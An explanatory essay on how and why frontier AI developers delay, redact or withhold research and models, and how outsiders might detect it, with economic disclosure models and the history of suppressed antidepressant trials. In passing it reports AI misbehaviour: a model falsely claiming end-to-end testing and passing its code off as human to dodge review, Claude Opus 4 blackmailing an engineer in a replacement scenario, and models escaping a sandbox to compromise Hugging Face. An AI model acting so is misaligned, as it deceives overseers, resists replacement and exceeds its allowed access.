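# When AI developers withhold research, and how outsiders could detect it

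## What does it mean for an AI developer to withhold research?

An AI developer withholds research when it could publish a result but delays it, publishes only part of it, or never publishes it. The question concerns frontier developers, the few companies that can afford to train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, the Google division that builds Gemini. For years such companies published many of their most important findings, and competitors built on them. They now keep much more to themselves, including, in some cases, their strongest models.

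### How results normally become public

A developer builds a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. Every stage uses compute, which means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, or the chips that perform it. A research result might be a better method for one of these stages, a measurement of what a model can do, the discovery of a weakness, or the model itself.

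AI developers publish results in several ways. A paper describes a method and its experiments in enough detail for other researchers to judge the work and often to repeat it. For example, *Attention Is All You Need*, by eight Google researchers, introduced the Transformer, a design for processing text, in 2017. OpenAI later built its GPT models on the Transformer, as Márquez recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. A technical report is a company's own account of one model, and the company decides how much of the method to include. A system card, or model card, describes a particular model's abilities, safety tests and known faults. Releasing a model is also a kind of publication, since anyone can then measure what it does, though not learn how the company made it.

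Before any of that, a company normally uses a new model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. A broader definition is more useful here, covering a company's use of its own model in its own work whether or not the public can use that model, because a model on public sale can also speed up its maker's research. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how companies used their systems internally. They also expected companies to keep a growing number of the most advanced systems internal, possibly for as long as those systems were in use.

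### Delay and refusal: Google DeepMind in 2025

An AI developer can withhold research in five ways: delaying publication, refusing to publish, publishing without the method, redacting an outsider's report, or keeping a model unreleased. Google DeepMind's publication rules are a documented example of both delay and refusal.

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had a reputation for sharing its work. More than two million researchers have used AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the structure of proteins, for which its head, Demis Hassabis, won a Nobel Prize in 2024. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made publication much harder. The newspaper drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

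The scientists described a six-month embargo on papers about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) that the company considered strategic. They also described a longer approval process, in which a researcher needed several approvals before publishing. Three former DeepMind scientists said the company was reluctant to release studies that might help competitors or show that Gemini was weaker than rival models, according to Investing.com's summary, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

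ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely. These included papers with sensitive information about the Gemini models, comparisons that put Gemini in a bad light and, in some cases, papers that revealed vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, which management feared would look hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* identifies OpenAI as one of those companies. An embargo on a training method slows rivals, while blocking an unflattering comparison protects no method and deprives customers and other researchers of evidence about a product.

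The rules angered some DeepMind staff. One researcher told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing is "a career killer", and some left over it. Another could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper for general use now. DeepMind did not deny the change, but said it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests, and that it still shared a great deal with academics.

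It is well established that the company now shares its research less openly. The company conceded that its policy had changed, and nine months later Hassabis said much the same on the record. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that because of commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. The length of the embargo and the list of blocked papers are less certain, because they rest on the word of anonymous scientists, and every outlet that repeated the story relied on the same newspaper article. Some of the alarm went further than the evidence. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that a project like AlphaFold would be unlikely to come out as readily under the new rules, but the embargo, as the scientists described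 it, applied to strategic work on generative AI, which is some way from research on protein structure.

### Publication without the method

A company can also publish on time but leave out the part that others could use. OpenAI did this in March 2023 with its GPT-4 technical report. The report contained test results, including examination scores, and a long discussion of safety, but no details about the model's size or architecture, the hardware, the amount of compute, the construction of the dataset or the training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. By contrast, the Transformer paper, published six years earlier, gave readers enough information to build a Transformer.

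Anthropic's recent documents are far longer but omit the same information. The *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages. The section on training describes a "proprietary mix" of public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It mentions the company's web crawler and the removal of duplicates, but gives no figure for size or compute and does not describe the architecture. The *System Card* (2026) for the next models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, repeats these paragraphs almost word for word and then spends about 300 pages on tests.

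Those tests include many results that a company might prefer to hide. In one example, the model falsely reported that it had tested a piece of work from end to end. In another, it tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. So Anthropic has been fairly open about how its models misbehave but has said almost nothing about how it builds them. Calling the company secretive would miss this difference, and so would counting the pages it publishes.

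### Redaction of an outsider's report

Developers sometimes show outside evaluators confidential material on terms that let the company cut what the evaluators write. The clearest case is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

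The terms of such arrangements are in dispute. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control over reviewers' publications until at least 5 October 2026. Anthropic answered that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, though it keeps the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that reviewers may disclose when it has made large cuts. Such disclosure matters because it lets readers know, as readers of METR's assessment do, that evidence is missing and roughly how important it was, whereas outsiders get no such notice when DeepMind blocks a paper.

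### A model kept unreleased

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview and announced that it would not make the model generally available, mainly because of the model's skill at attacking software. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access to some organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only, under the name Project Glasswing. It noted in a footnote that its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required it to restrict the release. This was the first time the company had published a system card for a model without making the model generally available. OpenAI had done the reverse with GPT-4, releasing the model but withholding technical details about it.

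Unreleased models have since become a larger issue. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both firms have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that staff are arguing over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The first claim fits the mathematical proofs that both companies have credited to unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since the company still uses it.

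### Publication lag, release gap and hidden progress

People tend to confuse three things that outsiders might want to measure. *Publication lag* is the time between when a company obtains a result and when that result becomes public. Some lag is inevitable because researchers need time to check and write up their work, and DeepMind's embargo adds to it. *Release gap* is the difference, in time or ability, between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. *Hidden progress* is a gain in capability or research speed that outsiders cannot yet see.

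Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro involved a publication lag without the other two. Google made the model free to everyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety testing, according to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release experimental. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) noted that the safety report was still missing on 9 April, an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. The report came out in mid-April, and Kahn and Nolan reported that an expert on AI governance found it meagre and worrisome. Throughout this period, anyone could test the model's abilities by using it. Google may have had a better model in-house, but the lag in this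 case did not depend on that.

With Claude Mythos the order of events was different:

- On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave its staff an early version. For the next 30 days the public knew nothing about it, so publication lag, release gap and hidden progress were all present.
- On 26 March journalists found a draft announcement in an unsecured data store, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a model it considered "a step change", as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reported. Outsiders now knew that the model existed and had only the company's description of its strength.
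- On 7 April the system card appeared, with detailed test results. The release gap remained, but the gain in capability was no longer hidden.
- On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of this class for the general public, an event that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, covered.

So in the nine weeks between the system card and Fable 5, the release gap was wide but there was little hidden progress. The June release closed the gap only partly. Fable 5 has the same underlying weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as the restricted Mythos 5, but when a request touches on cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic treats requests for help with building frontier models, such as work on pretraining systems, similarly because it does not want to speed up other developers. Customers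 therefore cannot use the public product to find out how good the underlying model is at AI research, the ability that bears most directly on AI R&D acceleration (the speeding up of AI research by AI systems).

A few days later the gap widened again, for a reason unrelated to withholding. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, and the company responded by switching them off for everyone, according to Sherwood News.

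Progress can also stay hidden without a release gap. A developer might sell its best model but keep secret a training method that will make the next one much cheaper, or its researchers might be working far faster than outsiders suppose. On research speed, METR thought it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of that judgement in November. Withholding can also hide a shortcoming, as it would if DeepMind blocked a paper in which Gemini does badly.

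### Who the outsiders are

Rival developers want to know which methods work so they can copy them or avoid an expensive dead end. They are probably the best-informed outsiders. People at leading laboratories told Albergotti that secrecy hardly slows the field and that companies might as well publish, because researchers change employers so quickly. Hassabis disagrees and considers the decline of open research one of the things holding AI back.

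People who forecast AI progress mostly have to work from public models. Fifteen weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos and the release of Fable 5. If every model had the same fifteen-week delay, a forecaster's trend line would be too low by a constant amount, but its slope would be right. If the delay is growing, the slope will also be too low, and the forecaster will underestimate how fast AI is advancing.

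Regulators want to know whether companies keep their promises, and what risks arise before a model has any customers. They may have more authority at that stage than they use, though they can use it only if they learn that the model exists. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release.

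Journalists want to know whether a company's conduct matches its public statements, and they are often the first to find out. The Financial Times learned of DeepMind's rules from scientists who worked under them, and Fortune reported the name Claude Mythos twelve days before Anthropic announced it.

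## Why would a developer delay or suppress a result, and why would it publish?

A research result is usually worth most to a company while nobody else has it, and publishing shortens that time. But publishing also brings recruits, investors and a reputation. The same reasoning can therefore lead a developer to withhold one result and publish another.

### Reasons to withhold

The most obvious reason to withhold a result is to keep a lead over rivals. Suppose a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute. Until its rivals find the method too, it can train a better model for the same money or sell an equally good one for less. Publishing the method would help rivals catch up sooner.

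Rivals can also imitate a model without a paper. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and the new model gains much of the other's ability at a fraction of the cost. Companies distill their own models to make small, cheap versions, but a rival can also buy access to a released model and train on its answers. This gives a company a reason to withhold its best model or hide part of what the model writes. When OpenAI decided in 2024 not to show users the raw reasoning its new models produced before answering, it cited competitive advantage as one reason.

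Some results would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as a reliable way past a model's safeguards. Others could harm the company itself. Authors and publishers have sued AI developers for copying their work, and a paper that lists the training data could give them evidence. Reporting test results honestly can also bring bad publicity, which a company can avoid by never running the test. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4, in an invented scenario where a company was about to replace it, often tried to blackmail the engineer responsible. Many headlines presented this as a fault specific to Claude, although Anthropic's researchers soon found similar behaviour in other developers' models.

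### Reasons to publish

Researchers build their careers on published work, so a company that forbids it must pay more or lose some applicants. Publishing also earns a company credit for an idea, and most of that credit's value is lost if a rival announces the idea first. A published method can also become a standard. In 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to other software. OpenAI and Google later adopted it, so their customers' tools now work with Anthropic's products.

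Investors need evidence of what their money has bought, and even news of a model that few people can use may affect them. In the week Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI sent some of its investors a note arguing that it had a computing advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026).

A developer can often get these benefits without revealing its method. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, for example, gave examination scores but not the method. Such a report still helps rivals a little, because they learn that the goal is within reach.

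### A rule for choosing

A simple rule combines these reasons. A company that cares only about its own gain should withhold a result if

*v*(*Ts* − *Tp*) > *B*

Here *v* is the value of one month's sole use of the result, *Ts* is the number of months until rivals find it themselves, *Tp* is the number of months they need to copy it once it is public, and *B* is the total benefit of publishing. The company has sole use for *Ts* months if it keeps the result secret and *Tp* months if it publishes, so the left-hand side is the value of the extra months from secrecy.

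In an invented example, a training method is worth $20 million to a company for each month that rivals lack it, rivals need two months to copy a published method, and publishing is worth $80 million. If rivals would take nine months to find the method themselves, secrecy keeps it exclusive for seven extra months, worth $140 million, so the company withholds it. If they would take only five months, secrecy adds three months, worth $60 million, so the company publishes. The break-even point is six months, so the same company might withhold or publish the same method depending on how quickly rivals would find it.

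The rule also clarifies disagreements over secrecy. The insiders who told Albergotti that secrecy hardly slows the field were in effect saying that *Ts* is hardly longer than *Tp*. A developer also loses little by publishing when copying is slow, as it is for a method that only helps a company with an enormous number of chips.

A company can also delay publication, as Google DeepMind does with its embargo. In the nine-month case, a six-month embargo and the two months rivals would then need to copy the method would give the company eight months of sole use, worth $160 million. If the delay didn't reduce the benefit of publishing, the total would be $240 million, compared with $180 million for never publishing and $120 million for publishing at once. In the five-month case, rivals would find the method during the embargo, so the company would get $100 million from sole use. Delaying would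 then earn more than publishing at once only if the benefit of publishing were still worth more than $20 million after the embargo, when a rival might already have published.

Real decisions are more complicated than this rule. A method loses value as better ones appear, and a company has to guess *Ts* without knowing whether a rival already has the method, in which case secrecy gains it nothing. *B* can be negative, as with an embarrassing test result, which gives the company a reason to withhold even something with no commercial use. The rule also leaves out everyone else's gains and losses, so it can help predict what a company will do but cannot justify its decision.

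### What researchers expect companies to do

Each month of sole use could be very valuable for a model that can do AI research, because the model would help its owner reach the next result sooner. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked, among other things, whether companies would release such models. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

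According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The results section covers the 20 people who gave a clear answer about research-capable models. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The different wording may explain the gap, and the second count is the more cautious one to use.

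Participants who expected secrecy mostly pointed to competition, which came up in 12 interviews. Ten raised the shortage of compute, because a chip serving customers cannot run the company's experiments at the same time. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' pay. A company in that position would keep its model in-house even if it had no interest in secrecy, because it would have a better use for the chips. Security or the spread of capabilities to others came up in six interviews.

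On the other side, money came up in ten interviews. A startup founder argued that people overestimate the chance of secrecy because the companies have to raise another $20 billion or so every year, and investors want to see revenue growing. Some expected the government to step in, and one thought the FBI would raid the company. Others said specialists in other fields would find profitable uses that an AI company could not find alone. Three thought secrets would leak anyway.

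One participant, a PhD student, described a middle option in which a company trains a large model, never releases it, and sells cheaper models distilled from it. The company would earn revenue and still have a wide release gap.

The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Ten of the 25 were found through recommendations and professional contacts. Another seven were found by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, so people who think a lot about the question are probably overrepresented. One author coded the themes alone, and Claude, made by one of the companies under discussion, sorted the answers for the charts. The study is better evidence of which arguments researchers find persuasive than of how many hold each view.

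### What silence tells an outsider

Outsiders might hope to learn something from a company's silence. Companies like to announce good news, so one that says nothing probably has none. In 1981 two economists worked out the conditions under which this reasoning holds.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may print it on the box, print something vaguer or print nothing, but may not lie. A buyer who sees "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty. Sellers know this, so each prints the exact number. Economists call this process unravelling. The best sellers disclose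 to stand out from the average, which lowers what buyers expect from those who stay silent, so the next best disclose too, and so on down to the worst.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism". The argument assumes that communication is free and that the buyer can detect any withholding. Grossman's version also assumes the buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples. These conditions seldom hold for frontier developers.

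Disclosure can be expensive because it helps rivals. Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, showed that when disclosure has a cost, some firms stay silent even though investors know that silence is a bad sign. In the apple example, suppose that a box is equally likely to hold any number from zero to 100, that the seller must print either the exact number or nothing, and that printing costs the seller the value of 20 apples. Sellers with fewer than 40 apples now stay silent, and buyers pay for 20, the average of the silent boxes. A seller with exactly 40 ends up with the value of 20 apples either way.

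In AI research, a developer probably loses more by disclosing a better result, because a better method helps rivals more. Suppose that labelling a box is free for most sellers, but that anyone with more than 90 apples would lose the equivalent of 80 by revealing the number. Sellers with more than 90 apples will then leave their boxes unlabelled, as will sellers with fewer than about 35. Buyers who understand this will pay for about 35 apples when they see an unlabelled box. They should also estimate a 22% chance that it holds more than 90, up from 10% for a box picked at random. Under these assumptions, silence is evidence of a major result, but most unlabelled boxes still hold fewer than about 35 apples.

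Outsiders can infer less from a company's silence when they are unsure whether it has a result to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gives this uncertainty as one reason managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting later earnings. If half the sellers had never counted their apples, buyers would pay for about 41 apples when they saw a blank box, and a seller who had counted 30 could stay silent and be mistaken for one who had not counted. An AI company that has never published a measurement of how much its models speed up its own research may have a startling figure, a disappointing one or none at all. Requiring companies to list the tests they had run, even without the results, would help outsiders tell these cases apart.

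### Openness and races

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers whether withholding is good for anyone other than the company. It treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. Bostrom judged the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly good, but he worried about the period when very advanced AI arrives. Open code and science would help followers catch up with the leader, and a leader with only a small lead could not adopt a safety method that took time or reduced performance without risking being overtaken. Openness about safety measures and goals seemed good to him in both periods.

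Bostrom's worry holds only if a developer with a comfortable lead would use some of it to work on safety rather than to pull further ahead. He also acknowledged that the answer depends on whose interests count, because people alive now gain more from getting AI soon, while future generations may gain more from getting it safely.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between zero and one. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster for everyone. The model also includes enmity, which is how much each team minds losing to another. At full enmity, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

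Surprisingly, they found that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Take two teams at full enmity whose capabilities may fall anywhere between 0 and 0.6. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker team has nothing to lose and drops all precautions. The stronger team then chooses only as much safety as its lead allows, which is 0.2 on average, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. More teams and more enmity also raise the risk.

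Under its assumptions, the model favors developers keeping quiet about how far ahead they are. It assumes that the first AI decides everything, and that each team chooses its safety level once, knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. It also has no government, customer or member of the public who could act on the information, so it leaves out the main benefit outsiders seek from disclosure.

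### Safety as a reason: GPT-2 and Astra

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but released only a much smaller version than the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights. It gave safety as its main reason, saying people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. In August two graduate students released their own replica of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so withholding the original had delayed public access to such a model by about six months. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the largest in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This does not show whether OpenAI was right to wait, since the model may have been harmless or the caution may have worked.

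OpenAI gave up much more when it partly paused work in August 2026. In July, it had disclosed that some of its models had escaped a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its own safety rules. It had given the news to a reporter first, and it told Axios that it would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

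OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run of this kind. The company admitted "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much compute as the activity it monitored. The largest run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did reach the critical level. The company said it would release the model soon but at first give only a group of testers access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities. It later chose not to release another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet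 the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

This episode is good evidence that safety concerns can delay a frontier developer. OpenAI published bad news about its own product and gave up research time while a close rival kept working. But the pause was narrow, since smaller training runs continued, and outsiders had only OpenAI's account of what had stopped. OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the effort legitimate but told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic maintained that same month that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary.

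### Safety as cover

Critics suspect that companies sometimes cite safety when they have other reasons for holding back. Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public drew this suspicion almost immediately. According to The Decoder, some observers wondered whether Anthropic had enough compute to offer such a large model widely. OpenAI made a similar point about compute in a note to investors, though as a rival it had an interest in doing so.

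A shortage of compute should lead to high prices or limits on use, whatever the customer asks about, while a fear of misuse should lead to limits on particular subjects. Fable 5 came with limits on particular subjects in June, which supports Anthropic's stated reason. Both reasons may have been true, though, since there could have been a shortage in April that Anthropic fixed by adding capacity in the nine weeks between.

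A related suspicion is that companies exaggerate the dangers of their models to make the models sound powerful. Some of Anthropic's investors seem to have considered such claims unhelpful. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* relays a report that they wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings. Another investor considered the warnings credible.

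A developer often has both safety and commercial reasons for the same decision, and then outsiders can't tell from the decision alone which reason mattered. Cases where the two conflict are more informative. OpenAI gave up something of commercial value when it delayed Astra, and so did Anthropic when it published the blackmail result. DeepMind gave up nothing of commercial value if, as its former scientists said, it held back studies that made Gemini look weak.

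### When the withheld research is about safety

Some of the research that companies withhold is about safety, meaning how to make models behave as intended and how to notice when they do not. Calvin French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI until 2025, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that much of the company's safety work goes unpublished and that OpenAI should do more to publish it. The reasons are probably mostly mundane. Writing a paper takes weeks that a team could spend on its next experiment, and many results are too small to justify the effort.

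Developers have better reasons to withhold some safety work. A method for defeating a model's safeguards should stay private at least until the developer has fixed the weakness. Other work improves both safety and capability, so publishing it would help rivals build stronger models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of answers, began as a way to make systems follow human wishes and then helped turn language models into commercial chatbots.

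Commercial reasons can also keep safety work private. A finding that a model deceives its users may attract attention from reporters and regulators. A method that makes a model more reliable is a selling point, and a company may want to be the only one that has it. Makers of self-driving cars appear to behave this way. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found that they treat what they learn from crashes as a competitive advantage and are reluctant to share it.

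The withhold-or-publish rule gives a poor result for safety research. Suppose a safety method is worth $2 million a month to the company that found it, secrecy would buy seven extra months, and publishing is worth $10 million. The company gains $4 million by withholding, while its rivals train powerful models without the method and outside researchers may spend months rediscovering it. Rivals who copy a safety method take away the company's advantage, as they would by copying an ordinary training method, but they also make everyone exposed to their models safer, and the company earns nothing from that. Customers will not correct this by themselves, because each bears only a tiny share of the risk of a catastrophe and has little reason to pay a supplier extra for reducing it.

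Companies can share such findings privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could prevent duplicated work and let a company warn its rivals without informing the press. It does little for academics, regulators or anyone else outside the group, who still cannot tell whether a company is sharing safety findings privately or has none.

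## How were suppressed drug trials discovered?

For decades drug companies left many unfavourable trial results unpublished, and researchers eventually measured how many. Companies run clinical trials before they can sell a new medicine, and most of these trials compare patients taking the drug with patients taking a placebo (a dummy pill). Doctors learn the results largely from medical journals, so an unpublished trial is unlikely to change what they prescribe.

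### Why trials went unpublished

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" for researchers' habit of publishing positive results more readily than negative ones (Sparks, *Prying Open the File Drawer*, 2009). In Rosenthal's worst case, journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the 95% that found nothing stay in a drawer. A drug that doesn't work could then look effective in the published studies.

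Drug companies also had a commercial motive to keep quiet about failed trials, which can cut sales. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline over unpublished trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children and adolescents. A 1998 internal memo that leaked in 2004 had advised that it would be commercially unacceptable to state that the drug had not been shown to work in that group. Other trials may go unpublished because journals like striking results, or because researchers who found no effect never get round to writing them up.

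### Comparing the journals with the regulator's files

Outsiders found the missing trials because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had a list of them. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in support of its application. It must say in advance how it will analyse the data and which measurement, the primary outcome, will decide whether the trial succeeded. It must then submit the results, good or bad, with the raw data.

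Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, used these files with four colleagues. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, worked in four steps:

1. They collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants. Four were on the agency's website, and colleagues had obtained the other eight on paper through freedom-of-information requests.
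2. They listed every trial that compared an approved dose with a placebo for short-term treatment, and noted whether the FDA had judged it positive, negative or questionable. There were 74 trials with 12,564 patients.
3. They searched for a journal article on each trial, matching them by details such as dose, number of patients and lead investigator. If they found none, they asked the company, finally by certified letter with a deadline.
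4. They compared the result that each article presented most prominently with the FDA's verdict.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded. The FDA's figure was 51%. The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA covered trials in which the drug had failed on its primary outcome, but they highlighted a better result instead. Nine of them left out the primary result.

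Turner and colleagues also measured how much this exaggerated the drugs' benefits. They used the effect size, which is the difference between the average results of the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data, an inflation of 32%. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. In the FDA's data, the trials that reached a journal averaged 0.37. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and favourable reporting of the published ones accounts for the other 0.04.

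All 12 drugs still beat the placebo. The study covered how well the drugs worked but not their side effects, and it probably overstated the number of unpublished trials slightly because it left out articles that combined several trials. It also could not establish whether the companies had never submitted the results or the journals had rejected them.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of 30 trials, 15 were positive, and journals reported all of them accurately. Journals also accurately reported seven of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six were never published. The remaining two appeared only in an article that pooled them, changed the statistical method, and reported a single positive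 result. Selective publication inflated the effect size by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs, and the inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

The improvement is real but uneven. Five of the six missing trials were of one drug, vilazodone, and there was no bias for the two newest drugs. The sample has only four drugs, so one company's practices can change the average a lot.

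### Reading the gap in the published studies

Outsiders often have no independent list of trials, but they can look for signs of missing studies in the published ones, most often with a funnel plot. This graph shows each trial as a point, with its measured effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Large trials sit close together near the top because chance affects them little, while small trials scatter widely at the bottom. The points form a symmetrical upside-down funnel if all the trials are included, but one bottom corner is empty if small, disappointing trials were never published.

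Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, turned this picture into a calculation. Each trial has a standard error, *SE*, the typical size of its chance error. The test fits a straight line to all the trials:

*effect* / *SE* = *a* + *b* × (1 / *SE*)

Multiplying both sides by *SE* gives *effect* = *b* + *a* × *SE*. So *b* is the effect expected in an infinitely large trial, and *a* measures how much the effect grows as trials get smaller. If small and large trials show the same effect on average, *a* is close to zero.

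Two invented trials show the arithmetic, though a real test needs many more. Suppose a drug's true effect is 0.3, and a large trial has a standard error of 0.1 and a small one 0.25. If both measure 0.3, the line gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.3. Now suppose only statistically significant results are published, so the small trial appears only if chance pushes its result above about 0.49. If it measures 0.55 and the large trial still measures 0.3, the line gives *a* = 1.7 and *b* = 0.13. The test correctly detects a problem, but its corrected estimate of the effect, *b*, is less than half the true one.

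To check the method, Egger and colleagues took eight meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, and compared each with a single large trial of the same treatment. Four disagreed with the large trial, each showing a bigger effect, and three of those had lopsided funnels. The four that agreed had no lopsided funnels. The researchers then found lopsided funnels in 38% of 37 meta-analyses from leading journals. They advised considerable caution in interpreting meta-analyses of a few small trials.

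A lopsided funnel can also have an innocent cause. Small trials may recruit sicker patients, who have more room to improve, or supervise treatment more closely, and so find larger effects that are real. Stuck, Rubenstein and Wieland (1998), specialists in geriatric medicine, replied to Egger and colleagues that the asymmetry in one case was probably due to real differences between the trials. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns in its handbook against equating asymmetry with publication bias. Many people equated the two anyway. According to *The case of the misleading funnel plot*, Egger and colleagues had listed other explanations, but many readers apparently read only the title.

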